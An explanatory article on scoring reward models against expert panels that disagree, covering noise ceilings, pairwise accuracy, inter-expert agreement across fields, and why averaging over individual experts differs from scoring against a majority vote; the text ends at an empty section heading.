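# Noise ceilings for scoring reward models against disagreeing expert panels

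## What does it mean to score a reward model against experts?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for better answers. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, use these scores in place of human judgment, which costs far more to collect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they adjust a language model so its answers get higher scores. They also use reward models to pick the best of several answers to one prompt. A reward model learns to score from the choices of people, usually crowd workers or contractors, who read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.

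Developers then want to know whether the model has learned good judgment or only the habits of the people who labeled its training data. A common check is to give experts the same kind of choice and count how often the model's choice matches theirs. This match rate is hard to interpret on its own because doctors, lawyers and scientists also disagree with others in their own fields. A score of 75% may be poor, or it may be close to the best any model could do. The noise ceiling is the highest expected score any model could reach, given how much the experts disagree.

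### How choices become scores

Most reward models learn through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives it in the form now in use. If the model gives answers X and Y the scores r(X) and r(Y), the probability that a judge prefers X is

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(X) − r(Y))))

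Suppose X scores 2.4 and Y scores 1.0. The formula converts the gap of 1.4 into a probability of 0.80 that a worker will choose X. The training penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the worker's actual choice, so it is 0.22 if the worker chose X and 1.62 if the worker chose Y. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average penalty over many thousands of pairs. Because the probability depends only on the gap, adding 10 to every score would not change the penalty.

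*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, this way. About 40 contractors labeled data for about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which yielded several pairs.

Workers often split on a pair. If four in five choose X, the average penalty is lowest at a score gap of 1.39, where the predicted probability of X is 80%. The gap therefore predicts how a group of labelers will split. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested such predictions in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) and found them very accurate for models trained only on choices about helpfulness. But the predictions apply to people like those who supplied the training labels, and a different group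 may split differently.

### Why developers bring in experts

The Anthropic researchers did not expect their crowd workers to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred answers with broken web links, and their choices matched the researchers' only about 63% of the time. A reward model trained on choices like these can give high scores to answers that merely look thorough. One of Anthropic's test items asked how US presidential elections work. One answer was an admission of ignorance, and the other was a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors (270 instead of 538). The reward models gave the fluent answer a much higher score.

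*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a related fault in which reward models scored broad, vague answers above specific ones that human judges preferred. Judging those pairs often took domain knowledge, so the researchers labeled them themselves instead of sending them to crowd workers.

Collecting more choices from the original labelers would do little to expose such faults. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it. A good result would show that the model fit those people's judgments, but not that the judgments captured what the developers cared about. Experts who labeled none of the training data provide an outside standard.

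Crowd workers and experts sometimes disagree even when the members of each group agree with each other. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 pairs, each judged by two crowd workers and two experts (people with a graduate degree in the relevant field). On 2,885 pairs, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of those pairs. Jha regards that figure as a floor because the selection leaves out the harder pairs. A reward model that perfectly reproduced the crowd workers' choices would be marked wrong on that 9.2% when scored against the experts.

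### Ten pairs and three experts

The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that the reference label marks as better. Guessing gives 50%. The reference label is the judgment the model is scored against, which may be one expert's choice, the majority of a panel, or a known correct answer. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard measure to test reward models against scientists' ratings of research ideas, counting a hit when the model gives the higher score to the idea that the scientist rated higher.

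The invented example below has ten pairs, a reward model and three experts. The experts are unanimous on pairs 1 to 4 and split two to one on the rest.

| Pair | Score of X | Score of Y | Model | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.0 | X | X | X | X | X |
| 2 | −0.3 | 1.2 | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.1 | X | X | X | X | X |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | X | Y | Y | Y | Y |
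| 5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | Y | Y | X | Y | Y |
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.0 | X | X | Y | X | X |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Y | Y | X | Y | Y |
| 8 | 2.2 | 1.9 | X | Y | X | X | X |
| 9 | −0.5 | 0.3 | Y | Y | Y | X | Y |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.8 | X | X | X | Y | X |

Against expert 1 the model misses pairs 4 and 8, so its pairwise accuracy is 80%. Against expert 2 it misses pairs 4, 5, 6 and 7 and scores 60%. Against expert 3 it scores 70%. Against the majority it misses only pair 4 and scores 90%. A developer could therefore truthfully report 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% for the same model with the same outputs, depending on whose labels they compare it with.

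Real evaluations show the same spread. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an AI judge (a language model that grades other models' output) rated the same 168 images. Cohen's kappa measures agreement after discounting the matches expected by chance. The judge's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58 against each person, and 0.73 against the majority of the four.

Evaluators sometimes also change the reference label between training and testing. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained reward models on one label chosen at random from the four MultiPref has for each pair, then tested them on the majority label. It also dropped ties, which made up about 26% of the individual labels. Dropping ties is common, but it means the accuracy describes only pairs labeled with a winner.

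Small technical choices also change the score, though by less. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, a newsletter post, reports that a strong reward model's accuracy on 985 prompts rose from 76.4% to 77.6% when the only change was the number of examples processed at once.

### The preference share, and why 100% is the wrong target

No set of choices could match all three experts on pairs 5 to 10. A model that copied expert 2's taste exactly would still score 100% against expert 2, but it would score 60% against expert 1, 50% against expert 3 and 70% against the majority. For most purposes, it would be a worse model than the one in the table.

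The preference share, p, is the proportion of all qualified experts who would prefer answer X in a given pair. If everyone would choose X, p is 1, and if opinion divides evenly, p is 0.5. Both extremes appear in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023), where judges split 11 to 11 on one pair of summaries and all made the same choice on another.

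When p = 0.8, the best a model can do is score X higher, and one expert in five will still choose Y. If each such pair is judged by one expert drawn at random, the model's expected score is 80%. Better training cannot recover the other 20 points, because the prompt and answers contain no information about which expert will judge. Imitating the experts' split by choosing Y on a fifth of the pairs lowers the expected score to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

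The expert who chooses Y has not necessarily made a mistake. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a paper on safety testing of mental-health chatbots, attributes the experts' disagreements to different clinical philosophies.

Pairwise accuracy also ignores part of what a reward model has learned about p. A gap of 1.4 corresponds to a forecast of 80% for X, and a gap of 5 to a forecast of more than 99%. On a pair with p = 0.8, the smaller gap gives the better forecast, but accuracy scores both the same because X has the higher score in both cases.

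Nobody observes p directly. When p is 0.8, three experts drawn at random will be unanimous about half the time. The unanimous votes on pairs 1 to 4 are therefore weak evidence that the whole profession would agree.

### Three questions behind one percentage

People tend to read a figure such as "72% agreement with experts" as an answer to three different questions: whether the model matches the experts, whether it agrees with them as much as a colleague would, and whether it is right.

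Pairwise accuracy directly measures how often a model agrees with the reference labels, but only for the field and labels the evaluator chose. In *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,331 pairs of answers to legal tasks, with labels verified by human annotators. The best model trained specially for judging reached about 78%, while the best general-purpose language model reached nearly 87%. Strong reward models had been among the top performers on earlier, general benchmarks. Huang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that general-domain preferences hardly transfer to law, which would make a high score on everyday questions a poor guide to how well a model matches lawyers.

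To compare the model with a colleague, we also need to know how often the experts agree with each other. In the table, experts 1 and 2 agree on six of the ten pairs, experts 1 and 3 on seven, and experts 2 and 3 on five, an average of 60%. The model's average agreement with the three experts is 70%, which looks mediocre in isolation but is higher than their agreement with each other. The same comparison can be made when the labelers are contractors rather than domain experts. Ouyang and colleagues' reward model predicted the choices of its own training labelers 72.4% of the time, and those labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

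*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement between experts as the benchmark for an AI judge. Three experts rated supportive conversations on 21 criteria. The median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the AI judge and the experts' median rating.

Such a comparison is only fair if the colleague does the same task. Bao and colleagues trained a reward model on scientists' survey ratings, and it reached 69% accuracy on the novelty of ideas in biology. They compared this with 61% for human peer reviewers, who were comparing conference submissions. The reviewers judged other people's finished papers, while the surveyed scientists judged AI-written ideas derived from their own work, so the eight-point difference may be due as much to the task as to the model.

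Whether the model is right depends on external truth, meaning a correct answer established without asking the panel, such as a confirmed diagnosis or a checked proof. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tests that use known correct answers from tests that measure agreement with preferences. It tests correctness, partly because preferences are subjective.

An expert can prefer one answer to another without considering it more correct. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, asked clinicians to choose between two AI answers to a medical question and to rate each answer for accuracy and harmlessness. In about 5,200 comparisons, clinicians rated the chosen answer no more accurate than the rejected one 39.0% of the time, and no more harmless 46.0% of the time. Most of these were equal ratings, as the chosen answer was strictly less accurate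 in only 2.1% of cases and strictly less harmless in 4.0%. Something else often decided the choice, and the answers' length, clarity and completeness predicted choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. A reward model that matched every choice could therefore have learned a good deal about presentation as well as medicine.

A reward model can be right and still be marked wrong for disagreeing with the experts. In pair 4 of the table, all three experts chose Y, and the model gave X the higher score. Suppose the prompt asked for a drug dose, and a later check of the calculation shows that X was correct and the whole panel was wrong. Pair 4 would still count as the model's only error against the majority, and its score would stay at 90%.

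## How much do experts disagree, and why?

Expert–expert agreement (A) is the chance that two experts drawn at random make the same choice on a pair. In the ten-pair example, it was 60%. Some real panels agree about as often, but researchers measure agreement with several statistics, and many figures come from ratings or yes-or-no verdicts rather than choices between two answers.

### Agreement by field

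In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) asked 20 professional designers to choose between two AI-generated mobile app screens at a time. Every designer judged every pair of screens, and two designers made the same choice 62.4% of the time. Agreement would be almost the same, at 62.5% (0.75² + 0.25²), if the designers split three to one on every pair of screens.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), a test of AI models on paid professional work, had experts compare finished pieces of work in their own occupations. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed 71% of the time. GDPval recruited people from law firms, hospitals and newsrooms, but the 71% is an overall figure for 44 occupations, so it doesn't show whether lawyers agree more often than editors.

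*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes a dataset in which physicians decided whether a chatbot's answer met a written criterion. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), psychiatrists rated chatbot answers on eight factors, such as empathy and potential harm, using five-point scales. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), experts on Chinese painting rated a set of works and also compared the same works in pairs.

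| Field | Panel | Items | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface design (Peng and colleagues) | 20 designers | 600 pairs | Matching choices; Krippendorff's alpha | 62.4%; 0.25 |
| 44 occupations (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Experts in each occupation | 220 tasks | Matching choices | 71% |
| Medicine (Borgohain and Mariathas) | 186 physicians, usually two per case | 29,511 cases | Cases with any disagreement | 22.5% |
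| Mental health (Jafari and colleagues) | 3 psychiatrists | 360 answers | Intraclass correlation, by factor | 0.09 to 0.30 |
| Painting (Zhao and colleagues) | 15 experts, five per category | 150 paintings | Kendall's W, from comparisons and from ratings | 0.80 and 0.70 |

Krippendorff's alpha is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers; by a common guideline, anything below 0.40 is poor. Kendall's W runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similarly several people rank the same items.

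The agreement rates in the table can't be used to rank the professions, because the agreement expected by chance differs between them. The physicians matched on about 77% of cases. They also judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so two physicians who answered at random at that rate would match on about 65% of cases. The designers matched on 62%, and two designers who guessed would match on 50%.

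Agreement also varies within a field. The designers agreed 72% of the time on screens with forms, but only 54% to 57% on login screens, camera screens, media players and terms-of-service pages. A value of A measured on other pairs could be off by 15 points, so an evaluator has to measure it on the same pairs that test the model.

Experts also disagree because they use rating scales differently. The most lenient psychiatrist gave an average score of 4.19 and the strictest 3.64. The intraclass correlation counts that gap as disagreement even when both would rank two answers in the same order, so the psychiatrists might have agreed more often on pairs. Designers similarly differ in how strongly they state preferences. Peng and colleagues also let them mark a screen as "much better", and the share of judgments marked that way ranged from 0.17% for one designer to 94% for another. Counting strength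 as well as direction cut agreement from 62.4% to 38.6%. The painting experts likewise agreed more in comparisons than in ratings, even when Zhao and colleagues equalized the number of judgments under each method.

### What divides the judges

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of everyday requests to chatbots, MultiPref (which Jha also used) and HelpSteer2 (in which three to five annotators scored each answer). They excluded pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, and found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They then read samples of these divided pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. The percentages for the causes add up to more than 100 because a pair can have several causes.

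| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
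| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than carelessness. The table only partly supports this, because a researcher can see that one answer is far longer than the other, but not whether a judge chose it out of preference or inattention. Researchers who labeled the same pairs also agreed only moderately on the causes of disagreement (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). Separating these causes requires further tests, a different one for each cause.

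An evaluator can measure an expert's inconsistency by showing them the same pairs again some weeks later. Suppose all experts hold identical views but each slips at random on 10% of pairs. An expert's two choices on a pair will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and so will the choices of two different experts. If experts match their own earlier choices 82% of the time but match each other only 62% of the time, random slips cannot explain the 20-point gap.

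Few studies have the same experts judge an item twice. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals, and had some of the proposals scored again about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by a point and 37.5% rose by a point. These shares are all multiples of one-eighth, so they may rest on very few scores. A one-point shift also need not reverse a choice between two proposals. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an older study in which pathologists saw the same breast biopsies twice and, in a borderline category, repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. The HealthBench physicians and the psychiatrists judged each item once, so nobody knows how much of their disagreement came from individual experts being inconsistent.

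An underspecified prompt leaves each judge to fill in the gaps. One of the psychiatrists said he or she had to imagine who would receive an answer, and that a colleague might imagine someone else. The direct test is to supply the missing facts and see whether agreement rises. Borgohain and Mariathas used a less direct test, based on a separate group of physicians' labels of which HealthBench prompts lacked context or were ambiguously worded. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of the cases with such prompts, compared with 13.2% where the prompt left no uncertainty. They disagreed on 13.4% where the prompt was clear but the medical question itself was uncertain, so doctors can apparently agree that an answer handles an open question well. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so clearer prompts alone would leave most of it in place.

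Experts may also share a list of criteria but weigh them differently. To find out, an evaluator can collect a separate judgment on each criterion, or ask for reasons on the pairs that split the panel most evenly. Peng and colleagues took the second route with 106 nearly tied pairs, for which 13 of the designers wrote 1,378 explanations. GPT-5 grouped these into four recurring trade-offs:

- a sparse screen or one that shows more options at once
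- a light, neutral style or a dark, saturated one
- decorative images or a plain layout centered on the task
- one prominent button or more features within reach

Both sides of such a split can see the same qualities in a screen and still choose differently.

Experts' own accounts of their criteria are a weaker guide. Lin and colleagues adjusted a language model to imitate each of their nine experts. When they added an expert's stated criteria to the background information, the model matched that expert's scores less often for seven experts and more often for one. This suggests inferring weights from experts' choices rather than from a questionnaire, but it doesn't prove that the criteria were wrong, because the experts wrote them down after scoring and the model was small.

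Experts from opposed schools of thought disagree more consistently, with one scoring lower than the other on item after item. Jafari and colleagues found this pattern on the factor covering a chatbot's statements about its own limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of answers a score of 2, including 163 of the 170 answers that another psychiatrist scored 4. In interviews, the strict rater said they gave high marks only if the chatbot reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. The lenient rater was satisfied if it did not claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. Repeating the ratings would not close this gap, because each psychiatrist was applying their own standard consistently.

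Differences in how readily individual HealthBench physicians judged a criterion met accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. That figure reflects only general strictness, so it would not reveal two schools of physicians who favored different answers but approved the same number.

Finally, some disagreements are mistakes. An evaluator can look for them by checking the answers against external ground truth, or by pointing out an error and asking the expert to choose again. The last row of the table above does not count mistakes by judges. An error in an answer can divide a panel because some members miss it, or because all of them notice it but disagree about how much it matters.

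A reward model's scores are little help in finding divided pairs. In principle, the gap between a pair's two scores should be smaller when judges disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested this by measuring how often a divided pair had a smaller gap than a pair on which judges agreed, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 40% to 49% for standard reward models. It was 58% to 65% for models they trained to predict a spread of opinion for each answer, which is better but far from reliable. An evaluator who wants to know where experts disagree still has to ask several experts about each pair.

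### How far better instructions help

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tests models that judge answers about images. Three annotators marked each answer correct or incorrect. In pilot rounds, some annotators objected to points that the image could not settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The revised instructions limited annotators to major errors and omissions, and explained what counted as a serious mistake in reading the image, in reasoning or in factual knowledge.

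The share of unanimous correctness judgments rose from 61% to 75%. When three annotators split two to one, one of the three pairs still agrees, so agreement between two annotators rose from 74% to 83%. For comparisons between answers, the share without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%.

Part of that gain came from narrowing the question. Annotators who ignore minor faults have less to disagree about, but a reward model scored against their labels gets no credit for noticing those faults. Yasunaga and colleagues then dropped comparisons on which annotators gave three different verdicts or a majority chose a tie. Such filtering makes agreement in a finished benchmark higher than it would be on the questions users ask.

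Specific rules can even produce agreement among non-experts. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes criteria developed with clinicians for judging chatbot answers to people with symptoms of psychosis. Non-clinicians who applied these criteria reached "substantial agreement". The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues also had detailed descriptions for every score and a 90-minute session to practice and discuss them, but their agreement was still poor. Instructions can settle what a question means, but experts who reject the standard behind a rule may keep applying their own.

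### One shared ranking or rival camps

Two different panels can both have an A of 62.5%. In one, all the designers share a ranking, and each departs from it at random on a quarter of the pairs. In the other, three-quarters of the designers always make the same choices as each other, and the rest always choose the opposite.

A table showing how often each two experts agree can distinguish random scatter from camps. With random scatter, any two experts agree on about 62.5% of pairs. With pure camps, members of the same camp always agree and members of opposite camps never do. Real camps would be less pure, but the table would still show high agreement within camps and low agreement between them.

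Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, used a different test, which counts cyclic majorities. A majority is cyclic when most judges prefer image A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Three equal camps can produce a cycle even though every member has a consistent ranking:

| Camp | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

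Here two of the three camps prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Cycles are less common when experts share a ranking and differ only by random error, because the errors tend to cancel out in a majority vote.

Panels of five graphic designers ranked four images for each prompt. Random rankings would have produced a cycle on 21.1% of prompts. The actual rate was between 6% and 15% on each of nine criteria, and on four of them it was too far below 21.1% to be explained by chance. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers had a weak shared ranking and no factions.

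The second half of that conclusion is too strong, because a low rate does not rule out two camps. If a panel of five contains two camps, each with a fixed ranking, the larger camp wins every vote and no cycle appears. A rate above chance is still evidence of camps. The test also needs at least three answers to each prompt, and many preference datasets have only two.

The work on app screens provides a third test. Peng and colleagues trained a model on one designer's choices, and it predicted that designer better than the same model trained on 20 times as many choices from the whole group. If the designers differed only by random slips, a designer's own choices would predict their other choices no better than a colleague's would, and the larger dataset should have given better predictions. These designers evidently had stable tastes of their own, although there could be 20 individual tastes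 rather than a few shared ones.

A single noise ceiling is misleading when experts split into camps. Suppose 70% of psychiatrists put safety first, 30% put keeping the user engaged first, and the two camps disagree on every pair in a test. A model that always sided with the larger camp would match a randomly drawn psychiatrist 70% of the time. That is the highest possible score, yet the model would disagree with 30% of psychiatrists on every pair. Scoring against the majority vote of a three-person panel would not solve the problem, because the smaller camp would hold the majority on about 22% of panels, and the same model would score 0% against those.

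## Should the model be scored against the panel's majority or against each expert in turn?

In the ten-pair example, the model scored 90% against the panel's majority, but an average of 70% against the three experts individually. Resnick, Kong and colleagues argue in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* that the average is usually the right figure to report, though evaluators often report the majority figure because a vote seems to cancel out individual quirks. Their argument covers classifiers in general, and a reward model that picks one of two answers is a classifier.

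### Two tests for choosing a reference label

The choice depends first on whether the task is objective, meaning that each item has one correct answer. If so, experts who disagree with that answer are mistaken; otherwise, their disagreement reflects legitimate differences in judgment. A tumor is either present or not, but whether a joke is funny depends on who hears it. Some tasks can be treated either way. A website can assume that its content policy gives a right answer for every post, or it can treat a post that 90% of raters find dehumanizing as worse than one that 60% do.

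The second test is equanimity, meaning that an error does the same harm on an obvious case as on a borderline one. A missed tumor harms the patient equally however hard it was to see, but a hospital may face more legal trouble over a tumor that 90% of radiologists would have caught than over one that only 60% would have.

Resnick and colleagues combine the two tests in a decision tree:

| One correct answer? | All errors equally bad? | Correct answers available? | Score the model against |
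|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Not applicable | Each expert in turn, then average |
| Yes | No | Either | Each expert in turn, then average |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The correct answers |
| Yes | Yes | No | No method has a theoretical guarantee |

They call the second row a pragmatic choice. Many formulas could penalize obvious errors more heavily, but evaluators can compute this one directly from individual experts' labels.

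A reward model dataset can contain pairs from several rows, with one prompt about a drug dose and the next about a letter of condolence. Even a single choice can mix judgments of fact and preference, as when the clinicians studied by Elhassan and colleagues preferred answers they rated no more accurate. In such a case, an evaluator could check the facts against a reference work and score the remaining preferences against each clinician in turn.

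### Why averaging over experts is unbiased

When there is no correct answer, Resnick and colleagues define a model's value as its expected score against a randomly drawn expert on each pair. This gives every expert's opinion equal weight. If a share p of experts prefer X, a model scores p on that pair for choosing X and 1 − p for choosing Y. The model's value is the average of these scores over all pairs.

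Suppose we draw one expert for a pair and give a model that chose X one point if the expert agrees and none otherwise. The expert agrees with probability p, so the model's expected score is p, which is what it should earn under this definition. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, so the same holds for the whole test. One expert's labels therefore give an unbiased estimate, neither too high nor too low on average. Scoring the model against several experts separately and averaging the results keeps the estimate unbiased and makes it less noisy.

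A majority vote breaks this equality. Suppose 60% of experts prefer X on every pair, and the model always chooses X. Its value is 0.6, but its score against a majority is the chance that most of the panel prefers X:

| Panel size | Expected score against the majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 98% |

As the panel grows, the score approaches 100%, although four in ten experts still disagree with the model on every pair.

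Majority scoring can also put two models in the wrong order. In an example from Resnick and colleagues, adapted here to pairs, 90% of experts prefer the longer answer on 35% of pairs, and 30% prefer it on the other 65%. A model that always picks the longer answer matches a random expert 51% of the time (0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.3), and a model that always picks the shorter one matches 49% of the time. With panels of three, the majority prefers the longer answer on 97.2% of the first group and 21.6% of the second. Scored against these majorities, the first model falls to 48.1% and the second rises to 51.9%, and larger panels widen this gap.

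Under both methods, a perfect model sides with the larger group on every pair, but the penalty for each error differs. Against individual experts, siding with the smaller group lowers the score by 80 points on a pair with p = 0.9 (90 minus 10) and by 20 points on a pair with p = 0.6, a ratio of four to one. Against the majority of three, the penalties are about 94 and 30 points, or roughly three to one. Against the majority of a very large panel, every error lowers the score by nearly 100 points. An evaluator who believes that all errors are equally bad could therefore defend using a very large panel, even on matters of taste. The proof shows that a majority score is a biased measure of average agreement, but not that average agreement is the only thing worth measuring. The majority of three is hard to defend on either ground, because it neither measures average agreement accurately nor penalizes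 all errors equally.

Majority scoring also hides whether any expert gave the same answer as the model. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested models that classify posts as hateful or offensive. On posts that divided the annotators, about 70% of predictions matched the majority label. About 30% matched an annotator in the minority, and majority scoring counts these as errors.

### When an expert's label is not a real preference

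The case for individual scoring assumes that each label records what the expert really thinks. Random slips that are equally common on all pairs lower the score but do not change the order of the models. If experts click the wrong answer 10% of the time, a model that would otherwise score 70% will score 66% (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), and every other model's score will move toward 50% in the same proportion. Slips that are more common on some kinds of pairs could change the order.

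Forced choices cause a different problem, because an expert who finds both answers acceptable still has to pick one and may do so out of habit, for instance by taking the longer answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied this effect with five language models that judged whether online comments were toxic. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored highest on agreement with the majority label. The researchers then assumed that 30% of the people who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic" as reasonable. On that assumption, Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched the human raters' decisions to allow or suppress a comment only 55% of the time, compared with 84% for a smaller model, Mistral Small.

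The result depends heavily on the assumed 30%, which could not be confirmed from the dataset. At 20%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was still the better judge. An evaluator can avoid guessing by letting experts mark both answers as acceptable.

### A correct answer that nobody can check

Majorities are more useful when there is a correct answer. Resnick and colleagues describe an imaginary classifier that is right 99% of the time, and raters who mislabel 20% of positive items and 30% of negative ones. The classifier scores 74% against one rater and 88% against the majority of five, where some of the raters' errors cancel out. The higher score is still 11 points below the classifier's true accuracy. Even a perfect classifier would score below 100% against any finite panel of such raters, because the majority will sometimes be wrong.

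Evaluators might accept scores that are too low if they at least ranked the models correctly. Resnick and colleagues show that no such guarantee exists for panels in general, and that a larger panel can do worse than a single rater. In pair terms, their example has three kinds of pairs and two models:

| Kind of pair | Share of test | Experts who choose correctly | Model C correct | Model D correct |
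|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 20% | 96% | 90% | 60% |
| Easy | 40% | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Hard | 40% | 54% | 80% | 50% |

The resulting scores are:

| Reference label | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 74% | 64% |
| One expert | 61.52% | 61.44% |
| Majority of three | 63.14% | 63.31% |

Scoring against one expert at a time ranks the models correctly, but scoring against the majority of a panel of three reverses the order. By the same arithmetic, a panel of five would also give the wrong order, and a panel of seven would give the right one. An evaluator without the correct answers can't tell which panel size to use.

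The reversal is less than a fifth of a percentage point, and few real tests could detect it. The disappearance of model C's ten-point lead is more worrying. That lead comes mostly from the hard pairs, where the experts do barely better than chance, so neither scoring method gives C much credit for being right.

Resnick and colleagues consider this situation uncommon. They argue that most objective facts eventually come to light, and that obvious errors usually do more harm than borderline ones. Expert tests of reward models may be an exception. Developers turn to experts partly because correct answers are hard to establish, as with a long proof or a rare diagnosis, and a wrong dose can harm a patient even if few doctors would have noticed the error. Resnick and colleagues advise managers to obtain correct answers for at least a sample of items, which is especially important for these tests.

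### Votes, discussion and adjudication

Until such a sample exists, evaluators have to rely on the experts' judgments. If each expert is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right more often than a single expert. But a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the panel shares, as on pair 4 of the ten-pair example.

A better reference label should raise a good model's score, but a higher score does not prove that the label is better. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models. The three researchers, all PhD students, independently labeled the same texts. Scoring the models against the researchers' majority label instead of each researcher's labels raised Krippendorff's alpha by 0.08 on average. Comparing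 the models' majority label with each researcher's labels instead raised alpha by 0.07.

The similar gains suggest that voting removes some individual scatter on both sides. Nakamura and colleagues warn that majority labels need not be more accurate, because a majority can override a defensible minority reading. The 0.08 gain is therefore to be expected from voting, whether or not the texts have correct answers.

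In adjudication, a third expert decides the cases on which the first two disagree. When there are only two possible answers, an adjudicator who judges independently produces the same label as a majority vote of three. Adjudication needs fewer judgments, because the third expert can skip every pair on which the first two agree. If they agree on 60% of pairs, it takes an average of 2.4 judgments per pair instead of three. It can produce better labels than a vote only if the adjudicator has an advantage, such as greater expertise, time to look things up, or access to the first two experts' reasons.

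Discussion lets experts point out evidence that their colleagues missed. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EditScore*, used it to build a test for reward models that judge edited images. Two experts examined five edited versions of an image together and talked until they agreed on a ranking. Luo and colleagues compared four such pairs of experts with four experts working alone:

| Criterion | Full agreement, working alone | Full agreement, in pairs |
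|---|---|---|
| Following the instruction | 90.3% | 93.3% |
| Preserving the rest of the image | 82.9% | 95.0% |
| Overall quality | 79.1% | 90.3% |

Agreement rose most on preserving the rest of the image, where one person can easily overlook a small distortion in the background. That fits the idea that discussion corrects oversights. But agreement also rose by 11 points on overall quality, which Luo and colleagues regard as more subjective, so some of the gain may come from compromise. No pairs in the study combined their rankings without talking, so it cannot separate the effect of discussion from that of having a second person.

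Luo and colleagues also report that the pairs' rankings matched the majority more than 97% of the time. They built that majority from all available annotations, apparently including each pair's own, which would inflate the figure.

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test for reward models that judge long research reports, shows a larger gain. Its annotators ranked reports independently and agreed 63% of the time, then discussed the inconsistent cases and reached about 85%. The discussion was meant to produce agreement, so the rise alone is weak evidence of better labels. Evaluators should also keep the independent votes, because they can't calculate expert–expert agreement (A) from a consensus.

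Sometimes the labeling rules cause the disagreement, and rewriting them helps more than settling each dispute. On one of their tasks, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and explained how to treat mixed cases, and alpha among the three researchers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Other experts would probably gain less, since the researchers wrote the new rules themselves and applied them to texts they had already labeled.

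### What happens when divided pairs are dropped

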